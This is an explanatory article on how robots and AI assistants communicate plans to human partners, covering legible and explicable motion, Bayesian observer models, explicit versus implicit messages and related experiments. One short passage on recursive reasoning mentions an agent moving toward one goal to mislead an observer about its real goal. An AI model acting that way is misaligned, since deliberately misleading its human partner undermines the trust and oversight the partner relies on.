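# Showing or telling: how a robot or AI system communicates its plan to a human partner

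## The planning problem and the two ways of informing a partner

Human-aware planning takes into account what a human partner knows, expects and is likely to do. Most of the research concerns robots that share a task with a person, though the same methods apply to software assistants. The robot or assistant usually knows things about its plan that its partner does not. It can convey them by acting so that the partner sees or infers them, or by sending a message.

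A person and a robot are cooking pasta. While the person fetches the pasta from the next room, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) uses this scene as a test problem and adds the rule that the pasta may go in only once the stove is on and the water is salted. If the person believes the water is unsalted, she may wait for the robot to add salt it has already added. The robot can prevent this by telling her the water is salted, or by waiting to add the salt until she is there to watch. A planner from the same group chooses between the two.

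The stove's state is an observable fact, because anyone in the kitchen can check it by looking. Whether the water has been salted is only inferable. Without a message, a person learns of it only by adding the salt herself or by seeing someone else add it, which requires co-presence, being in the same place while the action happens. When she misses something, the result may be a belief divergence, a difference between what the robot knows and what it estimates that she believes. Salting the water in front of her would have had the same physical effect as salting it behind her back, but a different epistemic effect, the change an action makes in someone's beliefs.

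### Plans and models

A planner is a program that searches for a course of action, and it needs a description of the task to search in. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard format, STRIPS, with five parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$$

Here $F$ lists the facts that can be true or false, $A$ is the set of actions, $I$ the starting situation, $G$ the goal and $C$ the cost of each action. A state is just the list of facts that hold at one moment, and whatever is missing from the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true ("adds") and the facts it makes false ("deletes"). Performing action $a$ in state $s$ therefore leads to the state

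$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a)$$

In the kitchen, pouring the pasta has the preconditions "stove on", "salt in pot" and "person holds pasta". The action adds "pasta in pot" and deletes "person holds pasta". A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it leads from the start to a state in which the goal facts hold. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost.

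This description leaves out uncertainty, which is a problem when one of the agents is a person. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for chance. Each action can lead to several next states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and each step brings a reward or a cost. Because the next state can't be predicted with certainty, the solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also allows part of the state, such as the partner's intention, to be hidden, so the robot works from a probability distribution over states. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes uses of both, including a POMDP planner that adapts to a person's intentions during a joint assembly task.

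The planning problem, however, requires two models. The robot plans with its own model, written $\mathcal{M}^R$ in the Arizona State literature. The person has a mental model of the robot, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, which contains her beliefs about its goals, abilities, actions and surroundings. Any of the five parts can differ between the two. She may have the wrong starting facts (the salt), the wrong goal, or a wrong idea of what the arm can lift or what a detour costs. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) adds differences in what the observer can see and how much planning she can do in her head.

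The robot has to plan with both models. With only its own, it would produce efficient plans that puzzle her, and with only hers, it might choose a plan that she expects but that it cannot carry out. It has no direct access to her mental model, so it has to rely on an estimate.

The planner also needs an observer model, which is an assumption about how the human forms beliefs from observed actions and messages. For the path of a moving robot or a reaching arm, it is often enough to assume that people expect short, direct movement. Task-level planning is harder because people differ widely in how they expect a job to go. Some groups have learned these expectations from many people's feedback, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that such a model will fit any one individual. Their doubt seems fair, and it applies to most methods in this field, since these methods are only as good as their initial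 estimate of the person.

### What a partner may need to learn

Not every false belief a human partner holds is worth correcting. *A Model of Compliant and Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2025) includes a case, in a later version of the pasta task, where the person misses the cleaning of the counter. Her false belief about the counter doesn't affect what she does next, so the robot stays silent. A fact is salient if it would change what the human does or how they judge the plan. There are roughly five kinds of salient facts.

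| Kind of fact | Example in the kitchen | Can an action show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | The stove is on; the water is salted | Yes for the stove; for the salt, only if the person watches |
| A goal | The robot wants the pot and not the pan | Usually, through the early part of the movement |
| The next action | The robot is about to drain the pasta | Often, once few continuations remain |
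| An ability or a limit | The robot can carry the lid; it cannot lift a full pot | An ability yes, a limit with difficulty |
| A reason | The robot goes the long way round because its arm would hit the cupboard | Rarely |

Goals and next actions are easy to show because the robot has to move toward them anyway. A limit is harder to show. The robot could try to lift the pot and fail, but the person might think it had malfunctioned. Reasons are the hardest to show because a reason involves comparing the chosen plan with one the robot rejected, and the person cannot see the rejected plan. Chakraborti and colleagues note that when the robot cannot carry out the plan its observer expects, communication is the only way left to reach common ground. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) also reports that implicit communication is difficult to use in complex interactions that involve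 decisions.

### Implicit and explicit communication

Implicit communication informs someone through the task actions they observe, with no separate message. Explicit communication uses a message, such as speech, text, a light signal or a projected image. A person and a robot can communicate implicitly while carrying a long object past an obstacle without speaking. In the system Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025) built for this task, described in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, the robot's pull on the object also shows the person which side of the obstacle the robot plans to pass on.

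Other authors distinguish explicit from implicit communication differently. Breazeal and colleagues use intention, defining explicit communication as deliberate and implicit information as inherent in behavior. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adopts those definitions for teams of learning agents, but in practice it separates messages on a dedicated channel from what teammates can learn from an agent's position. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, point out that people change the strength of their facial expressions when they know someone is watching, so the same smile could be explicit or implicit under the intention test. They instead call a signal explicit if the receiver interprets it directly and implicit if she has to infer its meaning.

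The disagreement matters most for deliberately exaggerated motion. Suppose a robot arm swings wide to the right to make clear which cup it is reaching for. The motion is explicit under the intention test, because the designer meant it to inform, but implicit under Campos and Adorno's test, because the observer still has to infer the goal.

Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, avoid this problem by classifying signals along two dimensions where others use one: whether anyone intended the signal, and how much interpretation it needs. Pointing is normally intended and explicit, though it becomes ambiguous if the robot and person use different frames of reference. Eyes that turn green when the robot detects a user are also a deliberate signal. Motor noise is unintended, but a squeak can clearly indicate that two parts are grinding together. In one of their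 cases, a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, turned in a circle to reset its navigation, and people took the turn for confusion or extra care, although nobody had intended it as a signal. A robot in view of people cannot avoid communicating implicitly, and its planner will affect what they believe even if it doesn't account for this.

For planning, the most useful test is probably whether the robot sends a separate message. By this test, pointing and lights are explicit when their only purpose in the task is to communicate. The wide reach is implicit because the robot had to reach for the cup anyway, and making the reach informative took only a little extra effort.

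Speech takes time to produce and attention to understand, as *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) notes from studies of human teams. *Timing the Message* (2025) objects that planners often treat a message as instantaneous or as a single time step, which hides how much it can delay an urgent response. Interruptions can also annoy people. In the experiment in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people busy with a secondary task did only slightly worse when a robot interrupted with a question, but they rated that robot as significantly less helpful and more distracting, so lost performance is a poor measure of annoyance. However, a robot that says too little can leave its partner waiting.

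Implicit communication can be fast and can need less attention, and Yang and Mavrogiannis add that it can survive noise and poor lighting. It is usually less efficient, however, because an informative movement may be longer or slower than the best purely functional one. Their controller explicitly balances reducing the partner's uncertainty against making progress on the task. Exaggerating a movement also helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that people became significantly less confident about the robot's intent once its movement strayed too far from what they expected.

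*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes the resulting choice between acting at once, which risks someone misreading the action, and constantly asking for confirmation, which is accurate but irritating. It also cites evidence that the balance may shift over a long collaboration, from asking first, to acting while talking, to acting without asking.

### Legibility, predictability and explicability

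Researchers commonly use three terms for understandable behavior. Legibility is how early and correctly an observer can work out the robot's goal from its behavior. Predictability is how well an observer can foresee the robot's next actions, often when the goal is already known. Explicability is how closely a plan matches what the human expects the robot to do.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference between legibility and explicability with a robot that moves on a grid and cannot go backwards. When the observer sees three possible goals, a route is legible if its first step rules out two of them, but not if it keeps all three open. When she knows that the goal is straight ahead, the straight route is explicable. A detour may be better for the robot because its arm sticks out and could hit a wall, but the detour looks like a mistake to an observer who has not thought about the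 arm.

If the observer knows that the goal is two cells to the right and two cells down, the robot has six shortest routes, all explicable. Starting with one step right and one step down leaves two possible continuations, while starting with two steps right leaves only one and is therefore more predictable. So an explicable plan can be unpredictable. The reverse also happens. Once the robot with the protruding arm is well into its detour, the observer may see exactly where it will go next and still find the whole route odd.

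Legibility, predictability and explicability also rest on different assumptions about what the observer believes about the robot. According to *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), work on legibility assumes that she is considering several possible models of the robot, one of which is correct. Work on predictability assumes that she has a single, correct model, while work on explicability assumes that she has a single model that may be wrong.

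Their office example shows how this can go wrong. A manager watches a robot fetching either coffee or mail, and the robot takes a turn after which it can no longer reach the mail. The turn is legible by the usual definition. However, a manager who has not narrowed the options to those two might think the robot is going to empty the trash. If she has narrowed them, the route is legible but, by the usual measure, inexplicable.

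Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found in experiments that legibility and predictability can contradict each other, so the choice of term matters. Authors still use such terms inconsistently. Chakraborti and colleagues found that "transparent" planning had been used to mean legible planning, and that early work on explicability had treated "explicability" and "predictability" as two measures of one objective. The review *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) describes the same problem across research on explainable agents, where authors use different words for one idea and one word for different ideas. When a paper reports that its robot was "legible", it is worth checking what the participants had to guess.

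### Two research lines

The Toulouse line of research began in 2006, when Rachid Alami's group at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS published *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning*. The group's planner, HATP (Human-Aware Task Planner), breaks a shared task into subtasks and divides them between robot and human. In *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, Montreuil, Clodic and Alami score each plan by adding the costs of its actions to penalties for breaking social rules, such as by leaving one agent with all the work. In their test, Bob was on the sofa and wanted a drink. A conventional planner without the penalties had the robot put the bottle on the sofa for Bob to pick up. HATP had Bob fetch the glass and the robot do nearly all the work with the bottle.

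Early HATP planned as if it could fully control the person. Its successor, HATP/EHDA, predicts the person's decisions instead of dictating them, but its first version still assumed that everyone learns of every action as soon as it happens. The pasta scene is designed as a case where this assumption is false.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University started from the observer's expectations. It introduced explicability as a measure for task plans, then developed explanations that correct the person's mental model, and later combined the two. It also extended legibility, a concept from Dragan and Srinivasa's work on robot motion at Carnegie Mellon, to observers who see only part of what the robot does. The human in the Arizona work is mostly an observer with a mistaken model of the robot, while the human in the Toulouse work has her own job and mostly lacks facts about the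 kitchen. A false belief in the Toulouse setting can therefore stop the whole task.

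## How actions and messages change what an observer believes

To inform a partner, a robot has to predict what she will believe after each thing it does or says. Planners commonly make this prediction with inverse planning, a model from cognitive science. In this model, the observer expects the agent to favor actions that serve its goal, and she infers the goal from the actions.

### Inverse planning

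The observer starts with a list of goals the agent might have and a probability for each. When the agent acts, she estimates how likely it would have been to take that action if it had each goal. She then raises her belief in the goals that made the action likely and lowers her belief in the others.

She doesn't expect perfect choices. In the usual version, the noisy-rational model, the agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones:

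$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible toward goal $g$. If only cost matters, it is the negative cost of the best plan that starts with $a$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she thinks the agent picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ she expects random choices, and at a high $\beta$ she expects the best action nearly every time. After seeing $a$, she updates her belief $b(g)$ by Bayes' rule:

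$$b'(g) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\, b(g')}$$

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with door A at one end and door B at the other, and a person watching it thinks both doors equally likely. The robot can step toward A or toward B. If its goal is A, the step toward A is better by 2, because the robot would have to walk back any step the other way. If its goal is B, the step toward A is worse by 2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the step toward A has probability

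$$P(\text{step to A} \mid A) = \frac{e^{0.6}}{e^{0.6} + 1} \approx 0.65, \qquad P(\text{step to A} \mid B) = \frac{1}{e^{0.6} + 1} \approx 0.35$$

Since she started with equal beliefs, seeing the step raises her belief in A from 0.50 to about 0.65.

Odds are often easier to work with. The step is $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$ times as likely under A as under B, so it multiplies the odds for A by 1.82. A second step toward A multiplies them by 1.82 again, which raises her belief to 0.77, and a third raises it to 0.86. These values depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the first step alone would have raised her belief to 0.88.

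Because only the ratio counts, an action can be informative even if it is a poor choice under every goal. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a maze with two goals and nine possible moves. At $\beta = 1$, the observer assigns a move south a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The move would surprise her a little under either goal, but it still raises her belief in A from 0.50 to about 0.62.

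An observer can use the same reasoning to infer what an agent believes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an agent that chooses actions according to the state it believes it is in, and an observer who infers the agent's goal and beliefs together. Someone who sees a robot salt the pasta water twice could then conclude that it has lost track of the first salting rather than that it wants very salty pasta.

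### Adding messages

Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, treat a message in much the same way as an action. Their observer asks how likely the agent would have been to send that message under each goal. They assume that at each step the agent sends a true message with probability $\alpha$, sends a false one with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise stays silent:

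$$P(m \mid g) = \begin{cases} \alpha / k_g & \text{if } m \text{ is true of } g \\ \epsilon / n_g & \text{if } m \text{ is false of } g \\ 1 - \alpha - \epsilon & \text{if the agent is silent} \end{cases}$$

where $k_g$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of available messages that are true and false of $g$. A message doesn't have to name a goal. In one of their mazes the five goals have colors and shapes, and the agent can send "green", "blue", "square" or "circle". It moves northeast, which makes two of the goals unlikely but leaves goals A, C and E tied. The message "green" then lowers belief in E, and "square" lowers belief in A, so the observer is left with C.

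In the corridor there is one message for each door. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the message "A" is four times as likely if the goal is A as if it is B, so by itself it raises belief in A to 0.80. The message is therefore slightly stronger evidence than two steps. To combine the message with a step, the observer multiplies their likelihood ratios.

| What the observer sees or hears | Odds for A | Belief in A |
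|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| A step toward A | 1.82 to 1 | 0.65 |
| The message "A" | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The message "A" and a step toward A | 7.29 to 1 | 0.88 |
| The message "A" and a step toward B | 2.20 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Silence | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

In the fifth row, the two channels conflict. *The Need for Combining Implicit and Explicit Communication in Cooperative Robotic Systems* (2018) gives the example of two people carrying a box. If one shouts "Stop!", the other is likely to interpret the shout differently depending on whether the shouter also tries to stop. In the corridor, a step the wrong way cancels much of the message's effect on the observer's belief.

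Miura and Zilberstein assume that the agent chooses its action and its message independently once its goal is fixed. Multiplying the ratios is only correct under this assumption. A robot that automatically announces whichever door it steps toward would break it. The message would add no information beyond the step, so an observer who counted both would become too confident. Repetition causes a similar problem. In the model, each message is new evidence, so hearing "A" twice would raise belief to 0.94. But a person who doubts that the robot knows where it is going probably won't be much reassured by hearing the message again.

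Silence is uninformative here because its probability is 0.5 whichever door is the goal. It becomes informative once its probability depends on the goal. Suppose the robot has a signal for door A and none for door B. Miura and Zilberstein's formula treats this as a special case, in which an agent with no true message to send is silent with probability 1. Silence is then twice as likely under B, and belief in A drops to about one third. The probabilities no longer add up to one in this case, and rescaling them gives 0.38. The observer can learn from the robot's silence only if she knows which signals it has.

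*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) derives messages from the agent's plan, which makes silence informative much more often. In its mazes, a human and a robot work together to collect one of four gems. The model works out the best joint plan for each gem and picks out the steps that the human would need to ask for, such as unlocking a door. The human speaks with probability 0.95 if there are such steps and 0.05 if there are none. In one maze, she can walk straight to the green gem but needs the robot's help to reach any of the other three. If an observer initially thought the four gems were equally likely to be her goal and counted her silence as evidence, the silence alone would raise the probability of the green gem from 0.25 to about 0.86.

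When she does speak, the observer can infer her goal from a request even if she doesn't name the goal. If she asks "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", the blue and yellow gems become more likely goals because they are nearer the blue door. The green gem becomes less likely because she would not have needed to ask if she wanted it.

### What each channel assumes

An action informs an observer only if she knows what else the agent could have done and how much effort each option would have taken. If a barrier in the corridor forces the robot to begin with a step toward A whatever its goal, that step has a probability of 1 under both goals, and an observer who knows about the barrier learns nothing from the step. An observer who doesn't know about the barrier will still raise her belief that the goal is A to 0.65. Similarly, an observer of the robot with the protruding arm will misjudge the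 effort its routes take if she hasn't thought about the arm.

The observer must also consider the right goal possible. If she gives it zero probability, watching more steps will never lead her to it, but a sentence could introduce it. This may be one reason actions work better for simple facts than for complicated ones. The same 2018 review describes an experiment by Pereira and colleagues in which one robot followed another while they moved a box together. The follower did about as well using the forces it felt through the box as it did with reliable explicit messages, but Pereira and colleagues doubted that forces alone could convey more complex data.

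Understanding a message takes much less knowledge of the task. The observer can understand "door A" without knowing anything about the robot's costs, but she has to interpret the words as the robot meant them and believe the robot. In the message-noise model, her trust depends on how $\alpha$ compares with $\epsilon$. If she thinks false messages are as common as true ones, she learns nothing from a message. If she thinks the robot never sends a false message, then $\epsilon$ is zero, a single "A" makes her certain, and nothing the robot does afterwards can change her mind. Building this assumption into a planner is risky because robots make mistakes.

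The model assumes that speaker and listener agree on what each message means, because it treats each message as either true or false of each goal. Ordinary speech is less exact. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* gives the example of a person at a desk who tells a robot, "It's dark in here." This is an indirect request, and what the person wants depends on the context. If the robot immediately acts on a plausible but wrong reading, it makes more work for the person it was supposed to help.

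In *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters that a robot understands indirect requests. Thirty-six people assembled, sorted and polished objects with a robot that either understood these requests or responded only to direct commands. People whose robot understood indirect requests rated team fluency, shared goals and trust higher. However, human experimenters controlled the robot's speech and arm movements for both groups, so the study measured the effects of correct interpretation but didn't test whether a robot can interpret requests correctly by itself. Participants also worried that misunderstandings in less ideal settings would make them lose trust in the robot.

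### When the observer knows that the agent means to inform

So far, the observer has assumed that the robot is only doing its task. Researchers call this the keyhole setting, because the agent acts as if nobody were watching. But if she knows that the robot chose an action partly to inform her, she should interpret that action differently.

The philosopher Paul Grice made this kind of recognition central to his account of meaning. On his view, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends to produce a belief in her listener, partly by getting him to recognize that intention. Listeners also assume that speakers are cooperative, which lets them infer things the words don't literally state. Grice called these inferences implicatures. For example, "I'm cold" can be a request to close the window. Actions can have implicatures too. Zhang and colleagues mention applause, which openly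 signals approval but can also suggest that an event is over.

Planning researchers usually describe this as a series of levels:

- **Level 0:** the agent pursues its goal and ignores the observer.
- **Level 1:** the observer interprets the agent as level 0. This is ordinary inverse planning.
- **Level 2:** the agent chooses actions and messages to influence a level 1 observer.
- **Level 3:** the observer knows that the agent is trying to influence her.
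- **Level 4:** the agent plans for an observer who knows this.

In the corridor, reasoning at a higher level makes the robot's first step more informative. Suppose a level 2 robot multiplies the noisy-rational weight of each step by the belief a level 1 observer would have in the true door after seeing that step. If the goal is A, the step toward A has a weight of $1.82 \times 0.65$ and the step toward B a weight of $1 \times 0.35$. The robot steps toward A with probability 0.77, up from 0.65. A level 3 observer who expects this will raise her belief in A to 0.77 after seeing one step toward A.

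If she instead suspects that the robot wants to hide its goal to the same degree, the two effects cancel and the step leaves her belief at 0.50. The same step could therefore bring her belief to 0.65, 0.77 or 0.50, depending on what she thinks the robot is trying to do. Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 paper makes the same point about an agent that heads for one goal to mislead an observer, who may infer the other goal once she realizes what the agent is doing.

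It is unclear how many levels of recursive reasoning a planner needs. Miura and Zilberstein (2024) give examples only up to a level 2 agent and leave the role of deeper recursion for future work. They note that the rational speech act model, an influential account of how people interpret language, suggests that listeners do reason recursively. A robot planner that assumes a level 1 partner will underestimate how much a level 3 partner has learned and may add messages she doesn't need.

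Ying and colleagues avoid the recursion by treating the human and the robot as one group with a shared goal and a joint plan. The observer only has to infer which shared goal best explains everything the team has done and said. They admit this is slightly odd, since members of a team with a single mind would have no reason to talk to each other, but they defend it as an approximation that needs less computation than the full recursive model.

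*Implicit Communication in a Joint Action* (Knepper, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea of informative action to teamwork. A diagram by Knepper in *Informal Specification in Human-Robot Teams* shows two partners who each have private knowledge and share common ground, which is what they mutually know and assume. One partner turns a fact into an action, and the other turns the action back into a fact. The action can be an ordinary part of the job. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Knepper describes functional actions that "carry meaning through the context in which they occur", with examples from hallway navigation and shared tool use. In a hallway, the shape of a person's path can show which side she means to pass on.

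According to Yang and Mavrogiannis, the second of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, Knepper and colleagues define implicit communication formally as minimizing the entropy of a probability distribution over possible goals. Entropy measures uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_g b(g) \log_2 b(g)$$

In the corridor, the observer's uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A step toward A lowers it to 0.94, the message "A" lowers it to 0.72, and both together lower it to 0.53. The underlying idea, which Yang and Mavrogiannis trace to Grice's implicature, is that a robot's departure from what its partner expects can itself inform her.

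Entropy is a flawed measure of good communication because it measures how certain the observer is, not whether she is right. Someone who is 88% sure of the wrong door has the same entropy as someone who is 88% sure of the right one. This matters less when either answer would do, as when two partners carrying an object past an obstacle only need to choose the same side. Yang and Mavrogiannis's controller, which works on that problem, treats both partners' movements as evidence about which side the team is taking and uses the resulting entropy to estimate the human's uncertainty. This implicitly assumes that the human draws the same conclusions as the robot.

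People seem to communicate this way with each other. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes body movements that serve a practical and a communicative intention at once. In *Explicit and Implicit Coordination of Joint Action*, strangers assembled a TV cart and coordinated mostly through actions that both advanced the assembly and informed their partner. But they first used speech, gestures and a photo of the finished cart to agree on its structure, and did so again before major steps, which made their actions easier to interpret.

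### How well the models fit human inference

The maze example comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who found in 2009 that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlated well with the probabilities from Bayes' rule, as Miura and Zilberstein report. Later studies have tried richer tasks.

Ying and colleagues tested actions and messages together. Each of 120 participants watched ten of twenty animated scenes from the gem mazes. At several points in each scene, participants selected every gem they thought the team might be after. Half of the participants also read an instruction the human gave the robot at the start. The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the correct gem.

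| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| People, actions and instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Model, actions and instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

People who read the instruction were at first much better at inferring the goal, but by the end those who saw only the actions had almost caught up. The instructions alone didn't settle the goal. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.925 for actions alone and 0.965 with instructions. Removing the instructions from the model while people still read them lowered the correlation to 0.87, so people were clearly using both the instructions and the actions.

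These correlations are impressive, but a planner also needs the probabilities themselves to be right, and the model was consistently more confident than people. A robot that relied on it might stop informing its partner too early. The best fits were at noise settings equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.5 to 1, but the correlations stayed high over a wide range of settings, so the experiment doesn't determine $\beta$ very precisely. Ying and colleagues also noticed that the model's inferences could go wrong when an agent stood idle for a few extra steps, which real robots often do.

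This experiment also differs from a working human-robot team. The instructions went from the human to the robot. The participants had nothing to do but watch, and they earned bonuses for accurate guesses. A cook who is busy with her own task and glances at a robot now and then may infer much less.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) examines how difficult people assume actions are when they interpret them. Its model, GenEA, gives the agent a body, adds some noise to its movements and simulates how objects fall. In one experiment, 60 people judged which first move someone had made after seeing blocks before and after they were rearranged, or which arrangement the person was aiming for after seeing the first move. GenEA's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.88. In a second experiment, where people judged whether the person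 had used one hand or two, the correlation was 0.93. GenEA also partly predicted how long people took to answer.

Shah and colleagues also tested a version without the physics. This version is close to the standard method for planning robots' tasks and movements, and it fit people's judgments significantly worse. In a third experiment, people rated how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. They rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than stone ones, presumably because light platforms tip over more easily, and so did GenEA. The version without physics rated the two materials the same. This is a practical problem for robots that use their own planner to stand in for the observer, because the planner may estimate the effort of an action differently from people.

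*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) also compared a physics-based model with human judgments, this time about agents' goals and relations. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while the other models' correlations were below 0.6. Both people and the model were less certain about goals than about relations because there were many more possible goals. A corridor with two doors is an unusually easy case because it has so few.

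There is much less evidence for the message-noise model. Miura and Zilberstein used $\alpha = 0.4$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ to test their planning algorithm in simulation, and list user studies of the observer model as future work. Ying and colleagues' results support the general idea that people combine words and actions in a roughly Bayesian way, but their messages came from a different model. So the 0.80 for the message "A" follows from assumed error rates, and a planner for real users would need measurements of how much those users trust the robot.

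## Legible behavior: actions chosen to reveal a goal

If an observer infers goals from actions, a robot can run the same inference before it moves and choose the movement that will let her infer the right goal soonest. Dragan and colleagues formalized this idea for reaching movements in 2013. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) is a longer account that adds a method for generating the movements and a second set of experiments.

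### Two inferences in opposite directions

When a robot's hand moves toward one of several possible goals, the motion is legible if an observer can quickly infer the goal from the first part of the trajectory. It is predictable if the whole trajectory matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People take care to write clearly when someone else has to read the result, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

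Both properties depend on a cost $C[\xi]$, which represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of the path. The predictability score is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so the cheapest trajectory is the most predictable. For legibility, the robot estimates what she believes when the hand has reached a point $Q$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\, \exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)$$

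Here $V_G(q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $q$ to $G$. The cost already spent is the same whatever the goal, so it drops out. What remains is how much closer the hand has come to each goal. The legibility score averages her belief in the true goal $G^*$ over the duration $T$ of the movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

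The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the hand is touching the object and the goal would be clear from any trajectory.

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimeters in front of a robot's hand, 10 centimeters to the left and right of center. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and a path's cost is 0.2 per centimeter. A direct reach is 41 centimeters long, while a bowed reach that passes 10, 14 and then 13 centimeters to the right of center is 45 centimeters long.

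| Part of the reach completed | Weight | Belief in the right cup, direct | Belief in the right cup, bowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Half | 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| All | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The weighted average is 0.60 for the direct reach and 0.71 for the bowed one. The bowed reach is therefore more legible, but it is less predictable because it is 10% longer.

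Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds legible paths by starting with the most predictable trajectory and repeatedly bending it in whichever direction raises the legibility score. The resulting motion is exaggerated, a standard technique in animation, although the planner isn't explicitly programmed to exaggerate. The closer together the goals are, the more it has to exaggerate. When the true goal lies between two others, the most legible path is the direct one, because a bend either way would suggest a neighboring goal. The planner may also steer closer to an obstacle than people expect if doing so makes the goals easier to tell apart.

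### The reaching experiment

In an experiment with 432 people recruited online, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether predictability and legibility conflict for real observers. Participants watched videos of a character reaching toward one of two nearby objects. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a person whose head was cropped out so that gaze could not reveal the goal. Each character had one trajectory that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

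Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated the match from 1 to 7. They rated the predictable trajectories 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. The other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. Their score rewarded early correct answers and gave nothing for wrong ones. The legible trajectories averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random times would have earned 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of trajectory explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

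The predictability result also failed for HERB, whose direct reach matched expectations no better than the exaggerated one. In a follow-up, five people each described a different way they thought HERB would reach. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, one expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The theory's cost function did not match what these observers expected. This mismatch seems to merit more attention than the small averages, because the method computes every score from that cost function.

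### How far to exaggerate

With two goals, each further bend away from the wrong object raises the legibility score a little, so the score doesn't limit how strange the path can become. This happens because the observer model assumes that a person will always choose between the listed goals. A real person may decide that the robot is broken or is going somewhere else.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost at a fixed limit, which they call a trust region, and optimize legibility within it. They tested seven limits on the dot, from zero (no exaggeration) to 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then leveled off. They had expected it to fall, and it apparently didn't because most people who saw the wildest paths answered at the very start of the movement. They then showed 90 more people only the first half of the movement. Confidence in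 the correct goal was higher at a limit of 40 than at zero or 320, and people who saw the wildest path were significantly more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

These experiments used videos. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also evaluated the motions in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. The results suggested that legibility and predictability improved task performance, fluency, trust and comfort.

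### From movements to task plans

A task plan consists of separate actions, such as picking up a block, so a robot can't adjust it gradually to reveal its goal. It has to choose different actions or a different order. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) calls this transparent planning. One reason they give for communicating through actions is that a person supervising a team of robots could not follow them all if each announced its intentions aloud.

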